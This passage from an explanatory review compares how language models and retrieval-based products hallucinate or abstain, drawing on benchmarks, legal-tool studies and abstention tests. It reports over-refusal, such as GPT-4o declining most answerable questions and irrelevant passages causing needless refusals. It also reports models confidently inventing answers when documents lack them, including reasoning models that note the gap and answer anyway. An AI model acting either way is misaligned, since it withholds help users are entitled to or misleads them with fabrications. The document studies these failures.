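The size of the reduction also depends on the questions and the documents. SimpleQA uses questions selected because models found them difficult, which raises the closed-book error rate. Retrieval was also unusually easy, because the collection held one document for each question and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer. A company's files will rarely be so complete. The 97% figure is closer to a best case than to what a typical user should expect.

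The other two products had similar error rates with different models. Google's gave false answers on about 3.0% of trials and CustomGPT.ai's on about 2.2%. On questions the documents could answer, all 70 of Google's errors and 98% of CustomGPT.ai's 64 came with retrieved sources attached. An attached source may not contain the answer, so these figures don't show whether the retriever found the wrong passage or the model misread the right one. In pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues checked the passages that CustomGPT.ai's product retrieved. In a third of its failures, the retrieved text contained the answer, but the product abstained or answered wrongly.

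### Eighteen questions the documents could not answer

For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the collected document did not contain the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues discovered this while checking the collection and kept the gaps as a test. A product that answers only from its documents should decline all 18. The researchers asked each product these questions three times, for 54 trials per product.

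| Product | Model | Answered | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | 3 |
| OpenAI | gpt-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | 6 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | 20 |

All 74 answers are grounding violations, but only 29 are factual hallucinations. The other 45 were true, probably came from the models' parametric knowledge, and would have counted as successes under a conventional accuracy score. The gaps still produced a disproportionate number of errors, since the 18 questions make up 1.8% of the set but account for 20 of the roughly 90 false answers Google's product gave in the whole experiment.

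Do Rosario and colleagues attribute the differences between products to policy. On their account, each product has a settled way of responding when its search finds little, and the generator is not malfunctioning when it answers anyway. They support this with the products' behaviour on the other 982 questions. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times there, and on 258 of those occasions its retriever had returned no sources. Google's product attached passages to practically every question and almost never declined. (The paper gives the number of abstentions as two in one place and four in another, while its overall rate of 0.2% implies about six in 3,000.)

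Eighteen questions are a small sample, and repeating them added little information because the products mostly behaved the same way each time. CustomGPT.ai's product answered three and OpenAI's answered four, a difference too small to rank them. The evidence that both differ from Google's product is much stronger. Treating the 18 questions as the sample, instead of the 54 trials, gives 95% intervals for the share answered of roughly 6–39% for CustomGPT.ai and 9–45% for OpenAI. If Google's product counts as having answered all 18, its interval is 82–100%, which overlaps with neither.

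The unequal prompts described earlier don't explain the contrast either, because OpenAI's and Google's products received identical instructions but answered 22.2% and 98.1% of the trials, respectively.

The differences between the models are harder to set aside. Google's and OpenAI's products use different language models, trained in different ways, and their retrieval systems choose passages differently. A retriever that always returns something gives the model material to answer from, while one that returns nothing below some level of relevance makes it obvious that the material is missing. The models may also have memorized different facts. Gemini 3 Flash got 33 of its 53 answers right, so it had evidently memorized a good number of the facts, which would make it more likely to answer. "Policy" fairly describes how the products behaved, but the experiment doesn't show whether that policy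 comes from the model, the retriever or the vendor's settings. Running one model behind all three retrievers would help separate these.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluHard* that tests of whether a model stays within supplied text also measure how well it follows instructions. A product that ignores an instruction to use only its documents may be bad at following instructions without being especially prone to making things up. The 20 false answers from Google's product are therefore clearer evidence of hallucination than its 33 true ones.

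The authors all work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product answered the 18 questions least often. They disclose this and released their logs, and OpenAI's product beat their own on the main score, but one of their scoring choices affects the ranking. They subtract points for each error and count a true answer to a knowledge-gap question as an error. With their heaviest penalty, nine points per error, CustomGPT.ai's product scores 0.645 and overtakes Google's at 0.588. If the true answers count as correct, Google's product scores about 0.70 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai's at about 0.67. The stricter rule suits a buyer who wants every answer to come from the company's own files, but it is less suitable for counting false statements.

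One hypothesis, from do Rosario and colleagues, is that a product that never declines to answer will fabricate answers about private documents, because the model has no memory of them to fall back on. They did not test this, since all their questions concerned public facts.

OpenAI's row is the most useful for separating the two causes of hallucination, because the same model also answered without documents. Closed-book, gpt-5.4 abstained on 16% of all questions. When it had documents that lacked the answer, it abstained on 42 of 54 trials, or 78%. The comparison is rough, since the 16% covers all 1,000 questions and the paper gives no closed-book figure for the 18 questions. The prompts also differed, and an instruction to rely on documents may lead a model to decline questions it could have answered from memory. But the large gap suggests that gpt-5.4 can decline far more often than it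 does closed-book. If so, many of its closed-book errors depended on its policy for when to answer as well as on missing knowledge.

### Search on and off in other tests

The size of the effect varies considerably between tests. Fan and colleagues tested models with web search on and off in conversations that began from 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was about 60% without search and about 30% with it. Search therefore cut the rate by about half, compared with 97% in the SimpleQA-Verified test.

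The difference depends partly on what counts as an error. Outside programming, Fan and colleagues split each response into individual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if its cited source did not exist or did not support it. Search makes it easier to find a real source, but the model must still report the contents accurately. In one of their examples, a response correctly identified the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Such errors remained common with search on.

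The model and the opening questions were the same in both settings, but the follow-up questions could differ because a second model wrote each one after reading the replies so far. Every prompt also asked for citations. Without search, a model can only recall sources or invent them, so this instruction may have encouraged hallucination more in the closed-book setting. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, so it doesn't show how often a model declined to make a claim.

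Language models make far fewer errors on short factual questions when they can search. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search has reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers are thought to be wrong, so a system can hardly score much higher. Fan and colleagues chose niche, open-ended questions because the older tests had become too easy for models that can search.

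Some benchmark suites score recall from memory and answers with search separately. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, give both scores for 15 models, along with how often each model abstained. Subtracting the correct answers and abstentions from 100% gives an approximate wrong-answer rate. (It includes a few answers that the grader could not classify.)

| Model | Wrong, from memory | Wrong, with search | Abstained, from memory | Abstained, with search |
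|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.2% | 11.8% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31.0% | 13.2% | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.5% | 9.9% | 14.0% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.3% | 18.5% | 5.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.4% | 9.6% | 67.6% | 22.5% |

All 15 models gave fewer wrong answers on the search test. A model's wrong-answer rate depends on how often it attempts an answer and how often those attempts are wrong, and GPT-5 mini shows why the two should be reported separately. From memory it attempted only 32% of the questions and declined the rest, which kept its wrong-answer rate low, but about half of its attempts were wrong. On the search test it attempted 78%, and only about an eighth of those attempts were wrong. The increase in attempts offset much of the effect of this improvement on its wrong-answer rate.

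These figures can't measure the effect of search directly, because the two tests use different questions. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept questions that could be answered from Wikipedia but that five open-weight models had all failed to answer. For the search test, they wrote or generated harder questions, many of which require combining several facts, and removed those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. Asking the search questions with search turned off would have given a matched comparison, although the filtering would have biased it against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

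One comparison with and without search comes from an earlier stage of the test. On a set of two-step questions, such as asking for the birthplace of someone's spouse without naming the spouse, Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. The gain may have been small because the model had to identify the right person before it could look up the right fact. Those models are now old, and on the finished test Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% with search.

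Between the memory test and the search test, the abstention rate rose for seven of the 15 models and fell for eight, so the figures do not support a general claim that search makes models bolder or more cautious. The two tests used different questions, which may account for part of this, but the questions changed in the same way for every model, so the models evidently responded differently to the change.

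System cards, the reports developers publish on their tests of a new model, rarely contain a clean comparison of search on and off. In a chart in GPT-5's system card, which covers real ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI reports that 4.5% of factual claims were incorrect for GPT-5 with reasoning, 9.6% for the version without it, 12.7% for the older reasoning model o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Error rates therefore still differ between models that have web access. GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, against 7.7 for o3, so its low error rate isn't simply a result of claiming less. The chart has no figures for the same traffic with browsing off, so it can't show how many errors browsing prevented.

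According to BingX's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.3 Instant With 26.8% Error Cut on March 3, 2026* (2026), a brief secondary report, OpenAI's internal tests in fields such as medicine and law showed the new model hallucinating 26.8% less than earlier models with web search and 19.7% less without it. The report doesn't give the underlying rates, so it doesn't show whether the new model made fewer errors with search than without.

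Search also helps models find and correct hallucinations in existing text. In a test described in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), models did this better and gave fewer uncertain responses when they had web search results. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, though some weaker models with search still did worse than the best models without it. Detecting errors is a different task from answering questions, and a model may be able to correct a claim that it would have made itself.

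### Legal research tools

Law is a harder test of retrieval, because the relevant documents can conflict, go out of date or apply only in certain courts. Companies have nevertheless sold retrieval-based legal tools as a cure for invented cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

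The researchers registered their questions publicly before the main test so they couldn't choose questions to suit the results. The 202 questions consisted of 80 on general legal research, 70 on particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 22 with a false premise and 30 on simple facts about cases. Legal experts graded the responses by hand. A second grading of 48 responses matched the first on 85.4% of the final labels.

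A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition combines factual hallucinations with a form of grounding violation. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations.

| Tool | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 18% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 17% | 62% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 25% |

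Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates for different reasons. Lexis+ AI gave a complete answer to most questions, and about a fifth of those answers were hallucinated. Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to just over a third, and nearly half of those were hallucinated. It searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases or statutes, so it often found nothing relevant.

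For comparison, Magesh and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4 without documents. It hallucinated on 43% of them, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), which reproduces the study's chart. At face value, retrieval reduced hallucination by between a quarter and three fifths.

However, GPT-4 and the legal tools differed in their instructions as well as in their access to retrieved evidence. GPT-4's prompt required it to cite cases and included the instruction "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary." Magesh and colleagues wanted answers specific enough to compare with those of the legal tools, but the wording discouraged GPT-4 from abstaining when it had no retrieved sources. The tools ran under their makers' own instructions, which were hidden. Some of the difference between 43% and 17% may therefore come from the prompt, and we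 cannot tell from the study how much.

The models were not matched either. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, making it the closest of the three to the baseline, and it showed the smallest improvement, from 43% to 33%. Even that pair may have used different versions of the model. Westlaw's answers were also long, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more room for errors, and a single false statement made the whole response count as hallucinated.

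Later studies also compare products more than they isolate retrieval. LLRX describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as those who used no AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval made more. The two tools ran on different systems, so retrieval alone may not explain the difference. In another test, from July 2025, ChatGPT with web search scored 80% for accuracy and specialised legal tools scored 78–81%. The specialised tools' advantage in accuracy had largely gone once the general-purpose chatbot could also look things up.

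In the preprint of their study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) examined why the legal tools still made errors. They compared each hallucinated response with the documents the tool had retrieved, and allowed a response to have more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's search often found relevant material that the model then misread, for instance by presenting a defendant's statement as the court's ruling, and better retrieval would do little to prevent such errors.

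Retrieval can also supply material for answering a question that rests on a false premise. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided, instead of reporting that it could find no judge by that name. They suspect that the search matched the word "judge" and the name Luther, which belonged to one of the parties in the case.

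## What do models do when the retrieved text lacks the answer?

In most recent tests, models abstain more often when they receive text that lacks the answer than when they receive no text. The best-known study of this case, from 2024, reported that retrieval made models abstain less often, but its figures combine questions whose answers were in the documents with questions whose answers were not. Both older and newer models still answer many questions when the documents they receive don't contain the answer.

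This case is the most informative for separating the two causes of hallucination, because the model has documents but still lacks the fact. If missing grounding is its only problem, it should do no worse than it does without retrieval, since the documents don't remove anything it learned in training. If it treats the documents as a cue to answer, it should abstain less often than it does without them.

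### Defining sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked whether RAG errors come from inadequate documents or from poor use of adequate ones. To distinguish these causes, they defined a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. The context must contain everything needed for a definitive answer.

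In one example, the question is what country Ali lives in. A context that says only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, since nobody can take a train from Texas to France. The reader may combine facts in this way but may not assume facts that are missing. For example, a context that says Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient to determine where Bob was born.

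The answer A′ doesn't have to be true. A page that misprints the year of Kalai's dissertation is still sufficient context for a question about the year. The label can therefore be used in a live system, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, then looked for a model that could do this automatically. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched the human labels in 93.0% of cases. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched them in 80.9%. Gemini's labels are therefore accurate enough for comparing large groups of questions, though about one in fourteen is wrong.

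They then applied it to three sets of questions:

- FreshQA (452 questions) covers facts that change over time, and comes with web pages chosen to support the answers. The rater judged 77.4% of its contexts sufficient.
- Musique (500 questions) requires the reader to combine two to four facts. Only 44.6% of its contexts were sufficient, even though the passages come with the dataset.
- HotpotQA (500 questions) draws on Wikipedia, and the researchers retrieved five passages for each question. About 44% of its contexts were sufficient.

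### How the 2024 models responded

A grading model marked each response as a correct answer, an abstention or a hallucination. The models were much more accurate with sufficient context, but they answered many questions correctly without it.

| Correct answers | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | Musique, sufficient | Musique, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
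|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% | 41.2% | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 44.1% | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 33.3% | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% | 6.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

Joren and colleagues report that the three larger models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, close to the 33–61% in the table. When these models failed with sufficient context, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. With insufficient context they abstained more, but they also hallucinated more, especially on questions that required several facts.

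The 115 hand-labelled cases give the full three-way split without relying on the automatic rater. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Model | Sufficient (63): correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient (52): correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 28 | 19 |
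| Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 2 | 16 | 5 | 29 | 18 |

All four models were far more likely to abstain when the context was insufficient, so they could apparently detect many of the gaps. They abstained in at least half of these cases, whereas the paper generally found that models with insufficient context hallucinate more often than they abstain. Gemini still gave a wrong answer in 21 of 52 such cases.

### Did retrieval reduce abstention?

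Retrieval appeared to make all three larger models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may increase a model's confidence, leading it to hallucinate when it would otherwise have abstained.

However, these rates include questions the documents could answer, where abstaining less is an improvement. Gemini's 100% matches its closed-book result on FreshQA, where 77.4% of contexts were sufficient. A model that answered every question with sufficient context and no others would have abstained on 22.6% of them, only four points more than Gemini did with retrieval.

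The figures also don't show how many of the additional answers were false. On each dataset, Claude's 52% abstention rate and its correct rate in the first table add up to more than 100%, so the two sets of results probably come from different runs or prompts. The prompt may also have discouraged abstention. It told the models to use only the search results and to finish with "The answer is:", and it didn't mention declining to answer.

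Mistral 7B, a much smaller model in the same paper, provides a cleaner comparison because its prompts with and without documents were nearly identical. Both included an instruction to respond "I don't know" if it was uncertain. On Musique, retrieval reduced its abstention rate from 29.8% to 11.8%. The share of its attempts that were wrong fell from 91% to 67%, but because it attempted more questions, its wrong answers fell only slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4% of all questions. If it had kept its closed-book attempt rate, the same improvement would have reduced wrong answers to about 47%.

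More than half of the Musique contexts were insufficient, so even if all of Mistral's abstentions were on those questions, it declined to answer only about a fifth of them. This fits the idea that documents encouraged it to answer. On HotpotQA, though, its abstention rate rose slightly with documents, from 7.6% to 9.2%, so the effect was not consistent even for one model.

### Newer models often abstain more

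Adding text that lacks the answer does not generally make newer models abstain less. It raised correct abstention in nearly all the tests by Thakur and colleagues, and gpt-5.4 also seemed to abstain more with incomplete documents than with none. Pagadala and colleagues saw abstention rise in some models too. Commercial products still vary widely, and the share of questions they answered in the test by Do Rosario and colleagues ranged from 16.7% to 98.1%.

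Irrelevant documents can make a model too cautious. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested small LLaMA models in English and small Qwen models in Chinese. They sampled 16 answers to each question to see how reliably a model knew the fact. Then they gave it ten passages that resembled the question but were irrelevant. The models refused more often and became less accurate, even on questions they had answered reliably without documents. Missing grounding can't explain this, since the passages removed no knowledge from the weights.

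When these models did answer, Zhou and colleagues found them strongly overconfident. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence in an answer (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. When they measured confidence by the agreement among sampled answers, the English score worsened from 0.127 without documents to 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, but improved to 0.026 when one of the ten was relevant.

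That result depends on the measure of confidence. When the models instead stated their confidence in words, irrelevant passages improved the Brier score under all four prompts, in both languages. The calculation also leaves out refusals, so the compared answers may come from different questions in each condition. The study is therefore stronger evidence that irrelevant documents can cause excessive refusal than that they cause overconfidence.

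### Benchmarks of unanswerable questions

Three benchmarks test whether models abstain when they should. Their main results can show how often models fail to do so, but not how much retrieval contributes, because they don't compare the same questions with and without documents.

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a method for generating unanswerable requests for any document collection. The requests fall into six categories, including underspecified questions, such as "Is a pet allowed?" with no location given, and "out-of-database" questions, which are on topic but have no answer in the collection. To create an out-of-database question, the system searches recent news for facts related to key phrases from the collection, and a language model turns a news item into a question. The system then retrieves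 the closest passages from the collection and checks that none contains the answer.

This procedure recreates what happens when a real RAG user's search returns relevant material that doesn't contain the answer. Peng and colleagues classed out-of-database questions as easy for models to reject and underspecified ones as hard. They tested 27 combinations of retrieval components, three language models and three prompts, and found that no configuration was best for every collection. The best prompt improved performance on unanswerable requests by about 80% with little loss of accuracy on answerable ones. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the rate of acceptable responses by 10.4%.

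*Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) extends this approach to questions that require several pieces of evidence. It describes 3,048 generated questions and compares them with UAEval4RAG's questions on four leading RAG systems.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, started with 100 answerable questions from Natural Questions, all of which its leading models had answered correctly from the original passages. Language models then altered the question or passage using 176 different methods, such as removing a chief executive's name or giving two conflicting revenue figures. The researchers kept an altered version only if every checking model approved it, which left 1,600 test items. A second set of 1,506 items used several documents per question.

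Each model had to either answer or give a code stating why it couldn't. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with one document, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best with several, at 47.4%. These scores understate how often models abstained, because a refusal with the wrong code counted as a failure. In the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it often gave the wrong reason for refusing. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

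Across models, those that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates. Missing information was the easiest defect for models to recognise, and many used its code for other problems too. The low headline scores therefore reflect difficulty with ambiguity or text at the wrong level of detail more than with text that simply lacks the answer. However, with several documents, models also answered far more often when they should have refused.

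*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of the three benchmarks, covers more than retrieval. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and was used to test 20 models. Some datasets supply a passage without the answer, and others remove the facts needed to solve a math problem. The share of unanswerable questions that models declined to answer ranged from nearly all in a dataset of questions with no known answer to almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

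Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they often invented the missing facts. Muhamed and colleagues, by contrast, found that letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer changed its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. The first test compared models with different training, while the second varied how long a single model reasoned.

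### Asking for a value that someone has removed

Models did much better in the 2026 study of epistemic honesty by Şenol and colleagues, which made it obvious that the answer was missing. A quarter of its 3,000 questions came with an invented document about finance, law, medicine, news or technology. The researchers replaced the value that answered the question with "[REDACTED]". Because the documents were invented, a model couldn't know the value from its training.

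For 259 of these documents, the researchers also asked the question with the missing value restored. Testing 14 models produced 3,624 gradable pairs of responses. The models abstained or hedged in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was present. They did both in 95.8% of pairs. The models could therefore abstain or hedge when needed without refusing everything, which GPT-4o failed to do in RefusalBench.

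Some models did worse than the average. On the full set of 750 redacted documents, the lowest combined honesty score was 0.379. Abstaining or hedging makes up three quarters of the score, because a correct answer was impossible, and calibration makes up the rest. Even if its calibration score was zero, this model was recorded as abstaining or hedging on at most about half of the documents. The program that classified the responses also made mistakes, and in a sample checked by people it undercounted abstentions and hedges.

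The marker made the task easier. Retrieved pages don't normally flag a missing answer, so the model has to detect that several plausible facts don't together supply it. The 96.6% is probably closer to a best case for recognising missing evidence than to a typical rate in RAG.

The study also compared models' scores on redacted documents with their scores on closed-book questions, which came without documents. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth of 14 on questions about fabricated entities but first on redacted documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first and eleventh, respectively. Scores on redacted documents had little correlation with those on the three closed-book categories (between −0.21 and 0.02), although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that doesn't invent details about a fabricated person also won't invent a missing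 contract value.

### Misplaced confidence or useful clues?

If a model abstains less often when given incomplete documents, the documents may have made it overconfident, or they may have contained enough clues to justify attempting an answer. The accuracy of the answers it gives instead of abstaining helps to distinguish these explanations.

On the 52 insufficient cases that Joren and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-4o attempted 20 and got 12 right, while Gemini attempted 26 and got five right. Under the earlier scoring rule, GPT-4o's attempts were worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer was no more than 1.5 points, but Gemini's were worthwhile only if it was less than about a quarter of a point. GPT-4o seems to have chosen its attempts reasonably well, while Gemini's record looks much more like misplaced confidence. The samples are small, and neither result shows what the same model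 would have done with these questions closed-book.

Joren and colleagues examined why models sometimes answered correctly without sufficient context. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. In other cases the model already knew the fact, or the rater had made a mistake. But many correct answers combined information from the documents with knowledge stored in the model's parameters. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context named the film's actresses, and the model had to supply the role itself. Models still gave some correct answers on insufficient contexts after the researchers removed every question the models could answer without retrieved text, so recall alone doesn't explain their success.

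Refusing every question with insufficient context would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict hallucinations from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. The system abstained when the predicted risk was above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but generally get a larger share of them right.

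This method raised the share of correct answers among attempted questions by up to 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using the model's confidence alone. The largest gains were on HotpotQA. Gemma showed no gain on Musique because the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight. The label evidently adds information beyond the model's confidence, but how much it helps depends on the model and the questions.

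Training Mistral to abstain was less successful. Its abstention rate was 11.8% before Joren and colleagues trained it on 2,000 Musique questions with their correct answers, and zero afterward. When they replaced a fifth of those answers with "I don't know", the rate after training was still only about 2%.

Neither reading covers a model that detects the gap and answers anyway. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning before giving a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside retrieval, in which reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but didn't abstain on the unsolvable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues caution that written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer. But if a model has detected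 that the evidence is missing, the error comes from its policy for when to answer, and better gap detection alone would not prevent it.

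## Why do errors remain when the model has the answer?

A model can give a wrong answer even when the right one is in its weights or its input. It may recall a fact under one wording of a question but not another. When given documents, it may answer from its weights instead, use the wrong passage, or fail to combine two passages. Missing facts don't explain these errors, and pressure to answer explains at most why the model didn't decline.

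An error that remains after retrieval is therefore not necessarily a sign of pressure. For example, the wrong answers that Joren and colleagues recorded despite sufficient context could have come from misreading.

### Facts the model knows but gets wrong

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) divided closed-book hallucinations into those that come from ignorance and those that occur even though the model knows the answer. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. To establish what a model knew, they collected six answers to each question, one made of the model's most likely words and five generated with some randomness. They counted a fact as known if all six contained the correct answer and as unknown if none did, and they set aside the rest.

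They then asked the known questions again under four different prompts:

- The "truthful" prompt asked for answers that were entirely factual and precise.
- The "persona" prompt made a similar request in the voice of an invented character.
- The "Alice-Bob" prompt, which contained typos, described two students taking a hard test and advised guessing over leaving a blank.
- The "snowballing" prompt began with three wrong answers to other questions, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

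The models got 4–24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the prompt and dataset. Snowballing caused the most errors (11–24%), but the models still got 4–12% wrong with the truthful prompt. With that prompt, Llama gave the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal, although it had previously answered "polar bear".

The Alice-Bob prompt is the only one of the four that openly encourages guessing, and its error rates were at most 2.7 percentage points above those of the truthful prompt. Most of these errors evidently happen even without encouragement to guess. However, no prompt invited the models to abstain, so the study can't show how many errors they would have avoided if given the chance to decline. The three milder prompts also included only one worked example, while the knowledge test included three, and this difference may have caused some of the errors.

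Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts but at most 3.2% of those on unknown facts. It corrected 17–34% of the errors on known facts even under the truthful prompt, which already made nearly the same request. Many of these errors were apparently so unstable that a small change of wording could reverse them.

This study is now old and used small models, but later work has continued it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) focuses on cases where the model has the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty. Allowing the model to abstain would probably prevent few of these errors, because it is not uncertain about its answer. *HACK* (2025) uses similar prompts to induce errors and concedes that its main prompts may not seem natural.

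In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models without trying to mislead them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. A fact counted as encoded, or stored in the weights, if the model could complete it when shown the preceding text of the article. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band played its first gig there.

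GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without written reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning helped the tested models recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The strongest models had encoded nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 points lower.

Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from how they were defined. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two heavily prompted tasks, but the model had to pass all four questions to count as knowing it. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, so the 95–98% figure doesn't apply to private or recent information.

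Even so, these results complicate the comparison between closed-book answers and RAG, because a document corrects an error whether the fact was absent from the weights or stored there but not recalled. Do Rosario and colleagues ran gpt-5.4 with reasoning turned off, so some of the false answers that retrieval removed may have been about facts the model already had. An experimenter can check for this by rewording the question or turning reasoning on before adding any documents.

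### Two similar scientists

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use facts they knew. Its ScientistQA benchmark pairs scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which one is being described. For example, a question might ask whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi was the physicist and university teacher who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The answer is Fermi.

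The researchers asked four model families 2,925 such questions, each at two levels of reasoning and without web search. When the prompt contained only the two names and the description, hallucination rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Random guessing would have given about 50%.

For each question, Hu and colleagues also asked the model two separate closed-book questions, or probes, about the decisive fact. One tested whether the model knew that the fact ruled out the wrong scientist, and the other tested whether it knew that the fact was compatible with the right one. In another condition, they gave the model both scientists' profiles.

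| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong when both probes correct | Share of errors with both probes correct | Wrong, profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% | 0% |
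| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53.0% | 0% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly. Of the other errors, most came when the model had missed only one probe, and models failed both in at most 5.5% of their errors. Missing knowledge still mattered, as Claude with low reasoning was wrong 19.0% of the time when it knew both facts and 39.7% when it didn't. A high share of Gemini's errors came on questions where it knew both facts, mostly because it answered both probes correctly on about 97% of the questions. Gemini also helped to write the questions, which may have made its error rate artificially low.

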